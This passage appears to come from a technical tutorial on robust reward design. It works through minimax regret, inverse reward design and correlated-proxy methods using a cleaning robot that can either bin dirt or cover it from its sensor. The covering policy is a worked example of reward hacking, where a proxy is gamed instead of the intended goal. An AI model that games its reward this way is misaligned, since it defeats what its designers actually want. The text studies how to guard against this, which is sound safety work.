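| Always clean | 1.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Clean once, then cover any remaining dirt | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cover immediately | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Cover immediately with probability 1/6, otherwise clean once and then cover | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The randomised policy in the last row minimises the maximum regret. If hidden dirt is worthless, this policy earns 0.83, while always cleaning would have earned 1.25. Designers who need a guaranteed amount of binned dirt should use the worst-case value, since low regret guarantees only that the alternatives were not much better.

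Checking the corners is also enough to bound regret. The best attainable value is the largest of several linear functions of w, so it is convex in w. Regret is this value minus the chosen policy's value, which is linear in w, so regret is convex too. The regret at any point is therefore at most the corresponding weighted average of the regrets at the corners. A model checker can compute the best value and the chosen policy's value at each corner, and the largest difference between them is a verified bound on the regret.

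When the set of rewards has many corners, Regan and Boutilier alternate between two problems. They find the policy with the lowest maximum regret against a short list of rewards, then find the reward under which that policy has the highest regret. They add this reward to the list and repeat until the new reward no longer raises the maximum regret. The search for the worst reward is slow because it uses a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. A faster approximation may miss the worst reward and understate the regret, so its result is not a guarantee. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a related rule to training and defines versions for when the worst-case search is only approximate.

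#### Regret depends on the alternatives

Suppose the designers install a vacuum that always bins the dirt in one step, earning 2 for every w. The randomised policy's regret at w = 0 then rises from 0.42 to 1.17, although its behaviour and reward haven't changed. The policy of always cleaning still earns at least 1.25, so a new option can invalidate a bound on regret but not a bound on value. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives this as a reason to estimate each stakeholder's priorities, which remain useful when the available policies change.

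Both criteria also depend on how the designers scale the candidate rewards. Dividing the sensor's reward by 10 leaves its ranking of policies unchanged but reduces the regret of always cleaning at that corner from 0.75 to 0.075. Always cleaning would then have the lowest maximum regret in the table.

#### Which questions to ask

Regan and Boutilier use regret to decide what to ask the user. They ask yes-or-no questions of the form "is this reward at least b?" If the robot's owner says hidden dirt is worth less than 0.5, always cleaning is best for every remaining w and the regret is 0, so the designers don't need an exact value. If the owner says it is worth at least 0.5, the minimax regret falls from 0.42 to 0.17, and one more question could reduce it further.

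When asked what a state is worth in itself, an owner might answer based on where the state leads. Marklund and colleagues studied this confusion, and Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that their method doesn't address it.

Later work varies the same approach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a written reward, corrects it with feedback and keeps track of the policies that could still be optimal. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers candidates that may differ in transition probabilities as well as rewards, and uses several policies instead of one. If the robot's designers could learn w before choosing between two policies, always cleaning and covering immediately, the better policy's value would never be more than 0.0625 below the best possible value.

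### The written reward as evidence

The previous methods treat all candidates alike. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use the reward that the designer actually wrote to judge which candidates are more plausible. They assume that the designer had a particular environment in mind and probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there. In their model, the probability that a designer with true reward w writes the reward v is proportional to

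exp(β × the expected true reward of a robot that optimises v in the designer's environment),

where a higher β describes a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability for each candidate.

In a simplified version of the robot example, w is either 0 or 1, with equal probability at first. The designer chooses between the sensor's reward and a reward for binned dirt only, β is 2, and the robot follows the best policy for whichever reward it receives. If the designer wrote the sensor's reward for a room without a rug, the probability of w = 1 stays at 0.5, because both rewards would have made the robot clean the room. If the designer knew about the rug and still wrote the sensor's reward, the probability rises to about 0.92, because a designer who considered hidden dirt worthless would probably have chosen the other reward.

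Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulated grids. The designer wrote a reward for reaching a target while preferring dirt paths to grass, in an environment without lava. In a new environment that contained lava, a robot that took this reward literally drove through it. A robot that treated the reward as evidence remained uncertain about the value of lava, which was absent from training, so it planned cautiously and went around. In another test, some cells looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to another, and the robot went to a cell that both sensors identified as the target.

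The calculation is difficult because it compares the written reward with every other reward the designer might have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the robot must also know the set of rewards from which the designer chose. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them as independent evidence. They would not be independent if the designer had the same false belief about every environment.

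Designers could run the corner check on a set of candidates whose probabilities sum to 0.99. The result would hold with probability at least 0.99 only if the model of how people write rewards were right. A model checker can't establish that, so these probabilities are not verified bounds.

### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

A wide set is more likely to contain the true reward, but it may include candidates that nobody believes are correct. Karwowski and colleagues considered all rewards of a given size whose direction lies within an angle θ of the specified one. They proved that the policy with the best worst-case value maximises the component of its frequency list in the specified direction, minus tan θ times the size of the component at right angles to it.

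In the earlier ten-minute example, where covering was twice as fast as binning, the best worst-case policy for an angle of 45 degrees bins 3.33 units of dirt and covers another 3.33. It covers so much because the set of candidate rewards includes one that counts only hidden dirt. If the designers instead assume that binned dirt is worth 1 and hidden dirt is worth between 0 and 1, the best worst-case policy bins 5 units and covers none.

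*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses the set of all rewards that have a given correlation with the specified one. A formula gives the worst reward in this set without a search, but estimating how often a policy visits each state remains difficult. The paper suggests minimax regret over a range of correlations as future work, because the assumed correlation could be wrong.

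If the set of candidate objectives omits the true reward, the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Suppose each cleaning attempt scratches the floor, and the owner values each scratch at −1. Over three steps, a robot that always cleans makes 1.75 attempts on average, so its expected true reward is 1.25 − 1.75 = −0.5. The proof that it earns at least 1.25 for every w is still correct, but none of the candidates accounted for scratches.

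Four of Pan and colleagues' nine wrong rewards had a wrong weight, and a range of weights could cover only those four. To cover the other five, the designers would have had to add another reward structure, such as one that includes political cost in the pandemic simulator.

A slightly wrong reward can also lead to substantial regret when designers learn it from data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) studies learning from a finite set of candidates that only approximates the true reward. It proves that, for every learning method, some true reward leads to regret of at least order √(Cε), where ε measures the approximation error and C grows as the data cover the relevant behaviour less well. With ε = 0.0001 and C = 100, this is 0.1, up to a constant factor. More data of the same kind can't remove this term, because it doesn't depend on sample size.
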